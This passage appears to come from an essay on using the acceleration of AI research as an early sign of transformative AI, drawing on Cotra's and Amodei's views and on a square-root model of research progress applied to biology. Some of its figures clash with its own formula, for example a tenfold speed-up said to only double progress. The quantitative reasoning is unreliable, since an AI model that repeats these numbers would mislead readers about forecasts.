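Acceleration is a useful criterion because evaluators can measure it years before national accounts show any change in growth, and because it captures the combined effect of thousands of agents and the people who direct them. It doesn't require the agents to work alone for days, so a company could pass the threshold with systems that fail both of Amodei's criteria. But it measures how quickly AI is improving on tasks with clear answers, and AI could improve quickly on those tasks without yet changing the world. We would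 therefore treat it as a warning that a transformative system may arrive soon. Cotra goes further and observes that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year.

Cotra's analysis also bears on biology, because it shows how much extra thinking it can take to double progress. AI capabilities depend on the computing used in training as well as on better methods. If computing isn't growing any faster, the methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Researchers have to test new methods, which takes computing too. If thinking and experiments matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to

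√(research labour × experiments).

With the number of experiments fixed, tripling the rate of progress takes nine times the labour. Later improvements are also harder to find. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, close to the twelvefold speed-up that staff report informally. By that estimate, making researchers ten times as fast has only doubled the pace of progress, even though AI research doesn't require waiting for cells to grow.

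If biology followed the same formula, a tenfold rate of discovery would take a hundredfold increase in research labour. Millions of virtual biologists could easily supply that, and Amodei's forecast would look modest. Under the harmonic mean, with thinking and experiments again equally important, extra thinking alone could at most double the rate. The forecast would then depend on whether AI could also increase the number of useful experiments, which would require it to run laboratories or invent faster ways to learn from experiments.
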